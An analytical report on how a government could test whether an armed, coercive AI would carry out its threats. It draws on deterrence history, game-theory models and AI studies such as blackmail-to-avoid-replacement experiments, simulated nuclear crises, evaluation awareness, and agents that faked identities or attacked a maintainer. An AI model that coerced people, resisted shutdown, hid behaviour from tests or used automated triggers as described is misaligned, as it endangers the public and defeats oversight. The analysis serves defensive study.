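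That reasoning treated delay as evidence of unwillingness, but even a resolute China needed time to decide and to move an army, so two quiet weeks after the crossing were almost no evidence about its resolve. The pause in November was hardly more informative. Suppose an observer thought it equally likely that China was preparing a larger attack or that it only wanted to keep the UN away from its border. If China would pause 80% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, seeing the pause should lower the observer's estimate of the chance of a larger attack only from 50% to 47%.

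The pause can't have caused the American confidence, since Kirk and the CIA had doubted that China would intervene before the fighting began. At most, it reinforced a belief that Americans already held. India had a similar experience in 1962. The Hindu reports that a Chinese official warned an Indian diplomat that China would act if Indian troops kept advancing. The troops kept advancing, and China launched its offensive three months later.

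A target can reduce this danger by working out before the test how long a resolute coercer would take to respond, and waiting longer than that. It should also look for signs of preparation, such as the prisoners Willoughby dismissed. An AI that could shut off a city's electricity in seconds might still wait for months if it wanted more data centres first, so a government would struggle to estimate how long to wait.

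### A small test mistaken for an attack

A coercer may mistake a small test for the start of an attack. This mistake is most dangerous if the coercer would lose its weapons by waiting to find out.

Suppose the government cuts the AI's electricity by 10% to see how it reacts. The AI would lose 5 by using its weapons, and 100 if the government shut it down before it could use them. If it thinks there is a chance p that the cut is the first step of a shutdown, its expected loss from waiting is 100p. Once p exceeds 5%, it expects to lose less by attacking, even if the government has no intention of shutting it down.

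Each side's fear can also increase the other's. The government knows that the AI may attack out of fear, so it has more reason to shut the AI down quickly, and the AI knows this too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this reasoning could lead two rational players to war, with a "multiplier" effect increasing a small initial chance of attack.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the Soviet Union came to fear a 1983 NATO exercise, Able Archer. Soviet officials had built a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American nuclear attack, but fed it mainly data that confirmed their suspicions. This bias contributed to a scare in which the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during the exercise. They would have used the same program to assess a deliberate test of a Soviet threat, though Able Archer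 was not such a test.

A government can explain the limits of its test in advance, as Western governments often did before sending weapons to Ukraine. This offers limited reassurance, because a government planning a real shutdown would give the same explanation. A safer test uses an act that could not be the first step of an attack. The AI is unlikely to mistake the late delivery of a building for an attempt to switch it off, but it has good reason to worry about interference with its electricity supply. The government should also avoid anything else that day that looks like preparation for an attack, such as moving troops towards the remaining data centres.

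### Accidents that neither side controls

A bluffing coercer can still be dangerous. Schelling argued that a state can frighten its opponent with a threat it would never deliberately carry out, by creating a risk that events will get out of hand. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe him, since both would die. But if he steps closer to the edge, he may slip and pull them both over.

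A bluffing AI's weapons might go off by mistake during a test, a risk that the earlier worked example set at zero. If each test carried a 1% chance of an accident, a government that tested the AI over all ten data centres would face about a 9.6% chance of at least one accident, whatever the AI intended.

The risk grows while armed forces are in contact. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war between two nuclear powers that neither would deliberately turn into a nuclear war. The longer they fight, the more chances there are for a false alarm, a misread map or an attack that damages the other side's command system. Evenly matched armies fight for longer. In the model, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

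n / (n + α / (p × (1 − p)))

where n is the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, α measures how quickly wars end in other ways, and p is the chance that the defending side would win. (The defender is the coercer here, since it threatens to fight if challenged.) The term p × (1 − p) is largest when the two sides are equal.

With invented values of 0.02 a week for n and 0.1 for α, a war between equals lasts 2.4 weeks on average and has a 4.8% chance of turning nuclear. If the coercer has a 90% chance of winning, the weekly risk is the same, but the war lasts less than a week on average and its chance of turning nuclear falls to 1.8%.

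The danger of accidents also changes who is willing to fight. To deter a challenge in Schram's model, the coercer must be strong enough to satisfy two conditions:

p ≥ 1 − α × v / (c + n × N), so that the coercer is willing to fight

p ≥ α × v / (c + n × N), so that the challenger is not

Here v is the value of the disputed thing, c is the weekly damage from ordinary fighting, and N is the damage from a nuclear exchange. Each side has its own v, c and N. A higher n makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier, because a more dangerous war frightens both sides.

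Suppose α is still 0.1, and c is 1 and N is 100 for both sides. If both sides value the disputed thing at 8, the second condition matters more. Raising n from 0.001 to 0.003 then lowers the coercer's required chance of winning from 73% to 62%, so the extra danger helps the coercer. If both sides value the disputed thing at only 4, the first condition matters more, and the same change raises the required chance from 64% to 69%.

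This gives a target another reason to be careful about what it infers from a test. A probe usually concerns something of little value to either side, so a coercer may let it pass because responding would be too dangerous for so small a matter, but might still fight over something larger. Schram's model doesn't directly cover probes, though. He excludes the Cuban missile crisis because its nuclear risk arose without a conventional war. The nuclear risk in the tank standoff at Checkpoint Charlie arose the same way.

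Schram suggests that nuclear risk can encourage states to act quickly and with overwhelming force. In November 1956, the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops into Hungary and crushed a revolution in about eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans may not have had time to intervene. The case fits the argument, but Schram acknowledges that a government has many reasons to end a revolution quickly.

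A slower test can be safer because it gives diplomats time to talk, as it did in Berlin. The delay there did little harm while three trucks sat at a checkpoint, but it was much more dangerous while loaded tanks faced each other. A government that wants time to negotiate should keep armed people, and weapons that can fire on their own, away from the place where it tests the threat. It should also avoid periods when warning systems are unreliable. In September 1983, a Soviet system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error. He might have found that harder if the Americans had been defying a Soviet threat at the time.

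### What the test reveals about the target

The coercer also learns from a test. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, describe the opening moves of a crisis as rich in signals about what each side will and won't accept. These signals are a problem for the target if the coercer pays attention and can change its plans.

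Suppose the government is a day late in handing over the first data centre, and the AI cuts one power line in response. The government then apologises and hands over the data centre. It has learned that the AI will punish delay, but it has also shown the AI that cutting one power line is enough to make it obey. The AI can now repeat this mild punishment at every later deadline and no longer needs to risk its larger weapons.

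The precautions a target takes before a test can also reveal what it fears. If the government evacuates one city, it shows the AI which city it thinks is in danger or most wants to protect. A test may also reveal what the target can detect. Suppose officials remove forty machines and watch a private channel for signs that the AI has counted them. If they hurriedly return the machines after reading a message there, the AI can work out that they have access to the channel. Saddam Hussein had a similar fear, and said he kept inspectors out of Iraq partly because their findings might have shown Iran how weak he was.

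A government could choose at random which data centre to deliver late, so that the choice doesn't show which one it values most. It could also decide beforehand how much punishment to accept before giving way. This would hide the least punishment that would make it obey, but only if it was prepared to suffer more than it had to. Officials should be especially reluctant to act on information from a secret source during a test, since the source may be more valuable than the test's result.

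### Making it harder for the coercer to back down

A coercer that would overlook a small act of defiance in private may feel obliged to punish it if the act is public and the coercer cares what its audience thinks. That audience could be voters, generals or other targets. In the earlier models, a bluffer may punish defiance to protect its reputation. An open test can create this motive where there was little before.

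Suppose again that the AI would lose 5 by using its weapons and that a missing data centre is worth 1 to it. If the government tests it in private, the AI lets the matter pass. But suppose the government runs the same test in view of three other governments that have received similar demands, and the AI expects to lose another 6 if they see it back down. It would now lose 7 by doing nothing, which is more than the 5 it would lose by using its weapons, so it punishes.

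Beardsley and colleagues describe a related dilemma. A state that escalates to show its resolve may strengthen its opponent's resolve instead, because the opponent's public and allies worry that backing down would invite further challenges. Restraint makes it easier for the opponent to back down but may also look like weakness.

How explicit the threat is also matters. Schwartz and Horowitz cite survey experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf in which Americans punished leaders for failing to carry out explicit nuclear threats, but not vague ones. If other audiences behave similarly, openly defying a precise red line is the most likely way to trap a coercer into acting when it would rather do nothing.

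A target can lessen the pressure by running the test quietly and giving the coercer an excuse to overlook it, such as the failed transformer. The excuse again makes the result harder to interpret. An AI that has threatened only one government and doesn't care about its standing with anyone else may not need an excuse.

### How states have answered small provocations

Beardsley and colleagues looked for patterns in 300 international crises between 1963 and 2019. They divided each crisis into the challenger's first move, the defender's response and the challenger's next move, and recorded whether each move was violent. A government that tests a deterrent threat would usually be the challenger in these data.

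A challenger's nonviolent opening act was more likely to meet a nonviolent response if the challenger spent heavily on its armed forces or had many allies. Beardsley and colleagues think restraint by a strong state doesn't look like weakness, so it doesn't tempt the other side to attack. One exception came in 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian fighter that had briefly entered its airspace, even though Russia was much stronger.

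Challengers with good human rights records were also more likely to respond to restraint with restraint. The same was true of states on both sides whose allies had many other alliances, perhaps because such allies don't want a reckless partner to drag them into a war.

A more speculative finding is that an opponent's response depended on what the first side had at stake. Violence was more likely to draw a violent answer when the side that used it had little to lose. Thirty-six low-threat crises were violent at all three stages, and many of these were border clashes that neither side expected to spread. When the first side faced a grave threat, its opponent was less likely to answer violence with violence or restraint with restraint. So if a government's survival is in danger, its opponent may not reward it for keeping its test peaceful.

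These results are fairly weak. The data confirmed only 5 of the 18 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold for statistical significance about one in twenty would pass by chance. Beardsley and colleagues graph the effect sizes but don't state them in the text. The data also leave out many of the probes planners would most want to know about. An event counts as a crisis only if a government sees a threat to its basic values, a limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. Acts of defiance that a coercer ignored would rarely qualify, so the data probably exaggerate how often small provocations lead to violence.

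### When a machine carries out the threat

A probe tests a coercer's resolve only if someone has to decide whether to punish it. If a machine carries out the threat, the probe tests what sets the machine off. When nothing happens, the target learns only that its act was too small or of the wrong kind to trigger the machine, not whether the coercer wanted to respond. If the target keeps probing until it finds the trigger, it suffers the full threatened punishment.

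The nearest real example is the Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which was only semi-automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

1. Someone had to turn the system on.
2. It then watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
3. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership.
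4. If it couldn't, it assumed that the leaders were dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

That official still had to act. A foreign government could have sent trucks to a Berlin checkpoint every day for a year without learning anything about Perimeter, because the system responded to nuclear explosions and broken communications.

An AI could similarly arrange for its weapons to fire unless it sends a signal every hour. A small power cut might then stop the signal and start an attack that the AI didn't want. The AI might be willing to tolerate the power cut but unable to stop the attack in time.

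An automatic threat may be easier to believe, since a machine would carry it out even if the result were ruinous. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. In the explicit threat, either Putin kept control of the decision to launch, or an AI system would launch automatically once it detected a NATO missile or aircraft. Members of the public read one of these two versions, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

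Both explicit threats, one automated and one controlled by Putin, worked better than the vague one. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The evidence that automation made the explicit threat more effective is more mixed, as the table comparing the two shows.

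| Study | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to cross the red line | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
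| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference: 39.1% and 38.5% | Lower: support fell by about 9 points | No clear difference: 28.2% and 26.3% |

In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told people outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the two later studies, which made the versions more alike.

The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Either explanation would mean that automation can discourage a test without making the threat more believable.

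The experiments measured what people said about an imaginary war, and participants in the automated version read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would rarely be so certain. It might suspect that the system didn't exist or that the coercer could still stop it.

Before testing a threat that may be automatic, a government needs to find out what triggers the mechanism, whether it is running and whether anyone can override it. It is safer to learn this from engineers and spies than by probing. If they can't find out, the government should avoid any act that might interrupt a signal, even acts it would otherwise consider trivial.

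### Complying has dangers too

Complying to avoid these dangers carries its own risk, because a coercer that gets what it wants may come back for more. Beardsley and colleagues give this as a reason states refuse to back down. A state that suspects its opponent will exploit a concession has less to gain by making one.

The worked example ignored this. It gave complying a loss of 30, as if the AI would never ask again. Suppose instead that after each demand the government obeys, there is a chance q that the AI makes another demand of the same size. If the government keeps obeying, its expected total loss is

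30 / (1 − q)

| Chance of another demand | Comply every time | Refuse outright | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 24.7 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 40 | 28.9 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 37.3 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 40 | 42.0 |

If the chance of another demand is 25%, complying is already as bad for the government as refusing without a test. If the chance is above about 55%, the government does better to refuse outright than to test, because it gains little by giving in even after a mild punishment.

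The argument for testing is much weaker against a very destructive threat. If carrying out the threat causes a loss of 1,000, testing is better than complying only when the chance of another demand exceeds about 83%. A government would need strong reason to think the demands will continue before it risked a catastrophe to avoid them.

These figures also depend on each demand doing the same harm and the coercer growing no stronger. An AI that collects data centres would probably grow stronger, and might then make larger demands or gain control of weapons it can't yet fire. If so, a test that is too dangerous today could be even more dangerous after the government has complied.

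## Whether AI systems carry out their threats

The worked example used invented probabilities for how an AI would react to a small act of defiance. Real ones are hard to get because most experiments on AI and threats count how often models make threats, which may not predict how often they carry them out. A model that threatens readily might do nothing when someone defies it. A government planning a probe mainly needs to know how likely the AI is to follow through. It also needs to know whether the AI's behavior when the stakes are small, as with a late delivery, predicts its behavior when they are large, as with a shutdown.

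### A simulated nuclear crisis

The most detailed evidence comes from a simulation run at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

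On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

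This design measures the signal-action gap, the difference between what a party says it will do and what it then does. The signals were not quite threats, however. Payne states in one appendix that neither side saw the other's signal until the turn was over, but in another describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the models saw signals only afterwards, a signal could affect an opponent only on later turns, through the sender's reputation.

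### How closely the models kept to their signals

Payne counted an action as matching a signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| Actions | Matched the signal | Went further than the signal | Fell short of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, all | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, below 200 points | 84% | 3% | 13% |
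| Claude Sonnet 4, 200 to 500 points | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, above 500 points | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Claude earned trust while the stakes were low, then did more than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Payne thinks this was deliberate. Claude's opponents did not adjust, although they could see its signals and actions for the previous five turns. If Payne is right, a government that tested this model over something small would have found it reliable and been badly surprised later.

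Part of the pattern may come from how Payne measured it. Fifty points covers several steps at the bottom of the scale, where a diplomatic protest scores 3 and a border incursion scores 50, but neighbouring options in most of the nuclear range are 75 to 150 points apart. If Payne used the same rule for each level, a model that went one step beyond its signal would count as honest in a conventional dispute but usually as deceptive in a nuclear one. Some of the excess may also be accidental, because the simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level move above the one the model had chosen.

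A bigger problem is that Payne seems to have sorted Claude's turns by the action it took. A target who wants to know how often Claude follows through would need them sorted by the action it announced. Suppose a model announces a nuclear strike ten times, but launches only four and makes a border raid the other six times. It also launches six strikes after announcing something milder. Of its ten strikes, 40% match the signal, 60% go further and none fall short, as in the bottom row of the table. Yet the model carried out only 40% of the strikes it threatened. Its six bluffs would appear among the low-level actions, since each ended in a border raid.

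The table therefore can't show how often Claude carried out a severe threat. Payne has put his full results online, so another researcher could sort them by signal and find out.

The most severe threat in Payne's games, worth 850 points, is to target the opponent's major cities and demand surrender. Claude reached this level in about two thirds of its 14 games but never attacked the cities. This doesn't prove that Claude was bluffing, because some games may have ended before it had to decide. But it does suggest that Claude's tendency to do more than it signaled did not extend to the most severe action available.

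"Low stakes" is also relative here, since actions below 200 points include all-out conventional war and moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. None of Payne's games was about anything as minor as handing over a building six hours late.

### How GPT-5.2 lost its reputation for restraint

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, while the other twelve had a stated deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight deadline games. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games, counting its game against itself as two, and in every deadline game it played.

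GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to expect restraint from it. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out a recent nuclear threat, and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

Gemini made a similar mistake in the Regime Survival game, which had a 20-turn limit. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but carried on with a conventional assault. On turn 19, it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign (several tactical strikes) and chose that action. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's record of signalling one action and taking another.

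The simulation then raised GPT-5.2's move by three steps, to full nuclear war, under an accident rule that gave any nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 did not choose full war, although Payne says it did in some footnotes. Only Gemini ever chose it deliberately, in a different game.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for not following through. But the model's signal on turn 19 was accurate, and the record doesn't show that it had planned a surprise. It may have failed to carry out one threat and then carried out a worse one when it had almost run out of time. Either way, a bluff on one turn gave the opponent poor evidence of what the model would do on the next.

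It is hard to tell how much the deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects. For example, the Regime Survival instructions included a warning that defeat would end the nation's independence and the line "all options must be considered", which could make a model more aggressive with or without a time limit. Payne writes in an appendix that GPT-5.2 also held back in a first-strike scenario when there was no enforced deadline. That would be better evidence that time pressure mattered, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

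Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which it would cross to avoid certain defeat. He can't check this from outside the company. If he is right, the AI in the data-centre example would be most dangerous when it faces a deadline of its own, such as a scheduled shutdown. It would be less dangerous at the three-day deadlines it sets for the government, because it can let one pass and keep running.

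### Threats that rarely worked

The models in Payne's simulation also made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. After the other 208, they stayed at the same level or escalated. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, of which 27% succeeded, and Claude made 34, of which 29% succeeded.

These figures measure how targets behaved, and the 27% is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Payne doesn't report how often a model carried out a conditional threat after its opponent ignored it, which is the number a government would need. He does say GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with matching action, but some of the threats were too vague to check, such as a promise to respond with "appropriate measures".

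Eight of the 30 options in the tournament were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. When the models de-escalated, they only fought less intensely. The mildest option they used was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9% of actions).

Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have made it easier for models to learn to escalate than to surrender, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring offers a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless the other side conceded at least as much on the same turn. The models couldn't see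 the numbers behind the options, but they could see who was gaining territory.

Language models can also respond strangely to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) found in early trials that some models seemed never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions to get more varied and sensible responses. A human government might respond to Payne's 285 threats very differently from a model, and a model might act differently against human opponents than against another model.

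Payne adds that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, as he expected. His results are most useful as a warning that the same model can look restrained in one setting and ruthless in another.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several developers would use blackmail to avoid being replaced. *Agentic Misalignment* describes the main experiment, in which each model managed email for a fictional company under instructions to promote American interests. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace the model with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

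The researchers never told the models to blackmail Kyle, but they deliberately closed off gentler options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind, that the rest of the board could not be reached, and that any successor would agree with him.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Other models blackmailed him much less often, including GPT-4o at 15% and Claude Haiku 3.5 at 10%. Llama 4 Maverick never did under the original instructions, but a small addition to them raised its rate to 12%. In variations on the experiment, either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to make some models misbehave. When the researchers removed both, they saw no misbehaviour.

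These rates measure how often a model made a threat, not how often it would have exposed the affair if Kyle had gone ahead with the shutdown. If the model exposed him before the shutdown, it would lose its only leverage, and after the shutdown it could not send anything. To keep its leverage and still carry out the threat, it would have to act at the last moment or arrange for the messages to go out automatically.

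The models also didn't always state a threat clearly. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle that it had information which could affect his career and personal life, and that the next seven minutes mattered, but it never mentioned the affair. A researcher who waited out the seven minutes might still struggle to decide whether the model had carried out such a vague threat.

The rates apply to models from 2025 in a situation designed to leave them few choices. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The experiment shows that a model can choose coercion without anyone suggesting it, but gives little idea of how often one would do so if it had other options.

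In a further experiment, the researchers told Claude to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. It misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. The researchers didn't control which conclusion Claude reached, so whatever led it to call a run real may also have made it more willing to blackmail. But if believing the situation was real caused the difference, tests would underestimate how often a model misbehaves when it thinks the consequences are real.

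### When a model recognises a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured this by showing 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work and asking how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be from a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance. On some sets of test transcripts, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability above 83% that the transcript came from a test.

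Judging someone else's transcript when asked is easier than noticing a test in the middle of a task. To measure such noticing, developers often count the transcripts that contain a remark about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. That may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines this unspoken awareness using a model that detectably changes its output when it thinks it is being tested.

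It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism* reviews several experiments with different results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. In a third experiment, the size and even the direction of the effect varied from model to model.

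Even a modest tendency to behave differently in tests could badly distort an estimate of how often a model carries out its threats. For example, a model might carry out 20% of its threats after the target refuses to comply if it treats the situation as real, but only 2% if it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will see it carry out 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% of these threats. A government that relied on that figure would underestimate the real rate by more than two thirds.

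Training can make this harder to detect. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

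The error could also be in the opposite direction, since a model that treats a scenario as a game may fire nuclear weapons in it precisely because nobody will get hurt. The instructions to Payne's models described fictional states called Alpha and Beta, which strongly suggested a game. The models may therefore have used nuclear weapons more readily than they would use real ones.

### Agents that met a refusal

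In two incidents in 2026, AI agents (AI models that can take actions on a computer by themselves) put pressure on a real person who had refused to cooperate with them. Neither incident is a clear case of a threat.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge. It gave them open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

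In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

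The agent responded to resistance with concealment and more persuasion. AISI's account doesn't describe the agent threatening the maintainer or punishing the refusal. But AISI stopped all the runs on 28 July, within an hour of its security alert, which may have prevented the agent from trying something else.

AISI also doesn't know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and describes the evidence as mixed. In some runs, AISI had set up the task incorrectly, so the agent thought it could succeed only by going outside the permitted limits. The setup error doesn't fully explain the agent's conduct, since agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

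The other incident happened in February, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular charting tool Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. According to The Decoder, the agent then researched his background and published an article attacking his character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the article an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

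The agent seems to have published the article as punishment for a refusal, without first threatening to do so, which is the reverse of a bluff. A government that looked only at an AI's stated threats might avoid crossing the AI's red lines and still be punished for an act it had never mentioned.

It is unclear how much the agent decided for itself. Its owner later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment, according to a copy of one of Shambaugh's posts on Longterm Wiki. Someone who writes an agent's instructions can influence how it reacts to rejection, even without approving each post. The blogger Matt says in *Misaligned PRs* that the agent later apologised. If so, it backed down after the attack had done its harm.

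Both agents wanted a volunteer to accept some code. MJ Rathbun wrote an angry article, while the agent in AISI's test used fake identities and sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Their behaviour shows that an agent doesn't always accept a refusal. It is much weaker evidence of whether an AI with weapons would use them, since writing an article or sending a malicious file takes an agent little effort and is very unlikely to get anyone killed.

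### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI carries out its threat after people partly defy it. Payne's targets were other models, and Anthropic's published rates measure only how often models made threats. The incidents involved real people, but these people refused outright, and the conditions were uncontrolled.

Researchers could adapt Tingley and Walter's laboratory game, in which defenders chose whether to fight a series of challengers. An AI would play the defender, and people would play the challengers for real money. The challengers could defy the AI's threats a little or a lot, and the AI would have to give up points to punish them. The researchers could vary the amount at stake to see whether an AI that overlooked small defiance also overlooked large defiance. They would need to sort the results by what the AI had threatened,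 so that its bluffs were easy to count.

They would also need many runs. A model that carried out 3% of its threats when refused would have about a 5% chance of carrying out none in 100 attempts. In the version of the worked example where the threatened harm was 1,000, the government should refuse only if the chance that the coercer was resolved was below 3%. A hundred runs in which the model carried out no threats would therefore barely be enough to justify refusing, even if the model behaved with real weapons exactly as it had with points.

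## How a government could test an AI's threat

No government has ever tested an armed AI's threat, so most advice on how to do it is inferred from how people have responded to threats from other people. This inference is most reliable for the work a government does before defying a threat. The United States has assessed nuclear threats from strangers for half a century, and much of that work consists of studying the threats rather than defying them.

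### Judging a threat without defying it

In 1970, the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note on his windscreen claiming that a nuclear device was hidden in the city and demanding money and safe passage out of the country. Reed writes in an article for the American Physical Society that the science in the note was garbled, but that an expert thought a drawing in a second note was roughly accurate. The Atomic Energy Commission had no procedure for such a case. The police went to the return address, an abandoned house, and heard from neighbours that a boy came by to mow the lawn. The 14-year-old's handwriting matched the second note, and there was no bomb.

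Four years later, someone threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless paid $200,000. The government hurriedly sent scientists to look for it (Richelson 2009, *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*). The threat was another hoax, but it led the government to create a permanent search team, NEST, whose members kept their ordinary jobs at the weapons laboratories and deployed when needed.

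Searching a city after every letter would have wasted a great deal of money. In 1978, Fred Jessen of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory therefore set up a programme to assess threats before anyone deployed. According to Reed, it reviews each threat in three ways:

- The technical review asks whether the threatened device or attack is feasible.
- The operational review asks whether the plan is practical.
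- The behavioural review asks whether the author has the resolve to go through with it.

Two teams always assess the threat and check each other's conclusions. The Black Vault's *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985), a notice of a report on the method, says the assessment also guides the search team once it deploys.

The behavioural review relies partly on language. *Threat Analysis* (Miron and Douglas, 1979) explains how investigators could search a message for clues to its author's background and psychology. In January 1979, an employee stole low-enriched uranium from a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, and threatened to send samples to newspapers and activists unless the company paid him. Richelson's documents show that Livermore sent out Miron's preliminary analysis three days after the date on his letter. The AI in the data-centre example also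 allows three days between demands.

Reed counts about 350 such threats since 1970, virtually all hoaxes. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* quoted a federal source in 1986 who said NEST had responded to 20 of more than 70 threats, while Richelson counts only about a dozen deployments by 1996. The sources may count different things as a response.

A review can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. If one threat in 350 is real, and reviewers flag 95% of real threats and 5% of hoaxes, only about 5% of flagged threats will be real. A 5% chance is enough to justify a quiet search, but probably not paying.

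This record is much more informative about ability than about resolve, because most of the extortionists had nothing to set off. An AI that has proved it controls weapons is not in that group, but a government could still use the three kinds of review. Engineers could check whether the AI's commands reach the launchers, and whether it needs people to fuel or repair anything. Other specialists could study the model's training records and its past behaviour when people refused it. Analysing its language would probably help less, since a language model can write in almost any style.

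Even an inspection can be dangerous if it involves touching the device. In August 1980, police found a bomb containing 1,000 pounds of dynamite at Harvey's Casino in Lake Tahoe, Nevada. An attempt to disarm it set it off, though nobody was hurt. Engineers who trace the AI's link to its launchers should leave the link alone until they know what would happen if it broke.

### Rehearsing the ultimatum with copies

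If the government or the developer has a copy of the model, it can run the copy through a simulated ultimatum. People would defy the copy a little or a lot and count how often it carried out its threat, as in an adapted version of Tingley and Walter's game. But unlike in that game, the copy would have simulated weapons and the same demands and deadlines as the armed AI.

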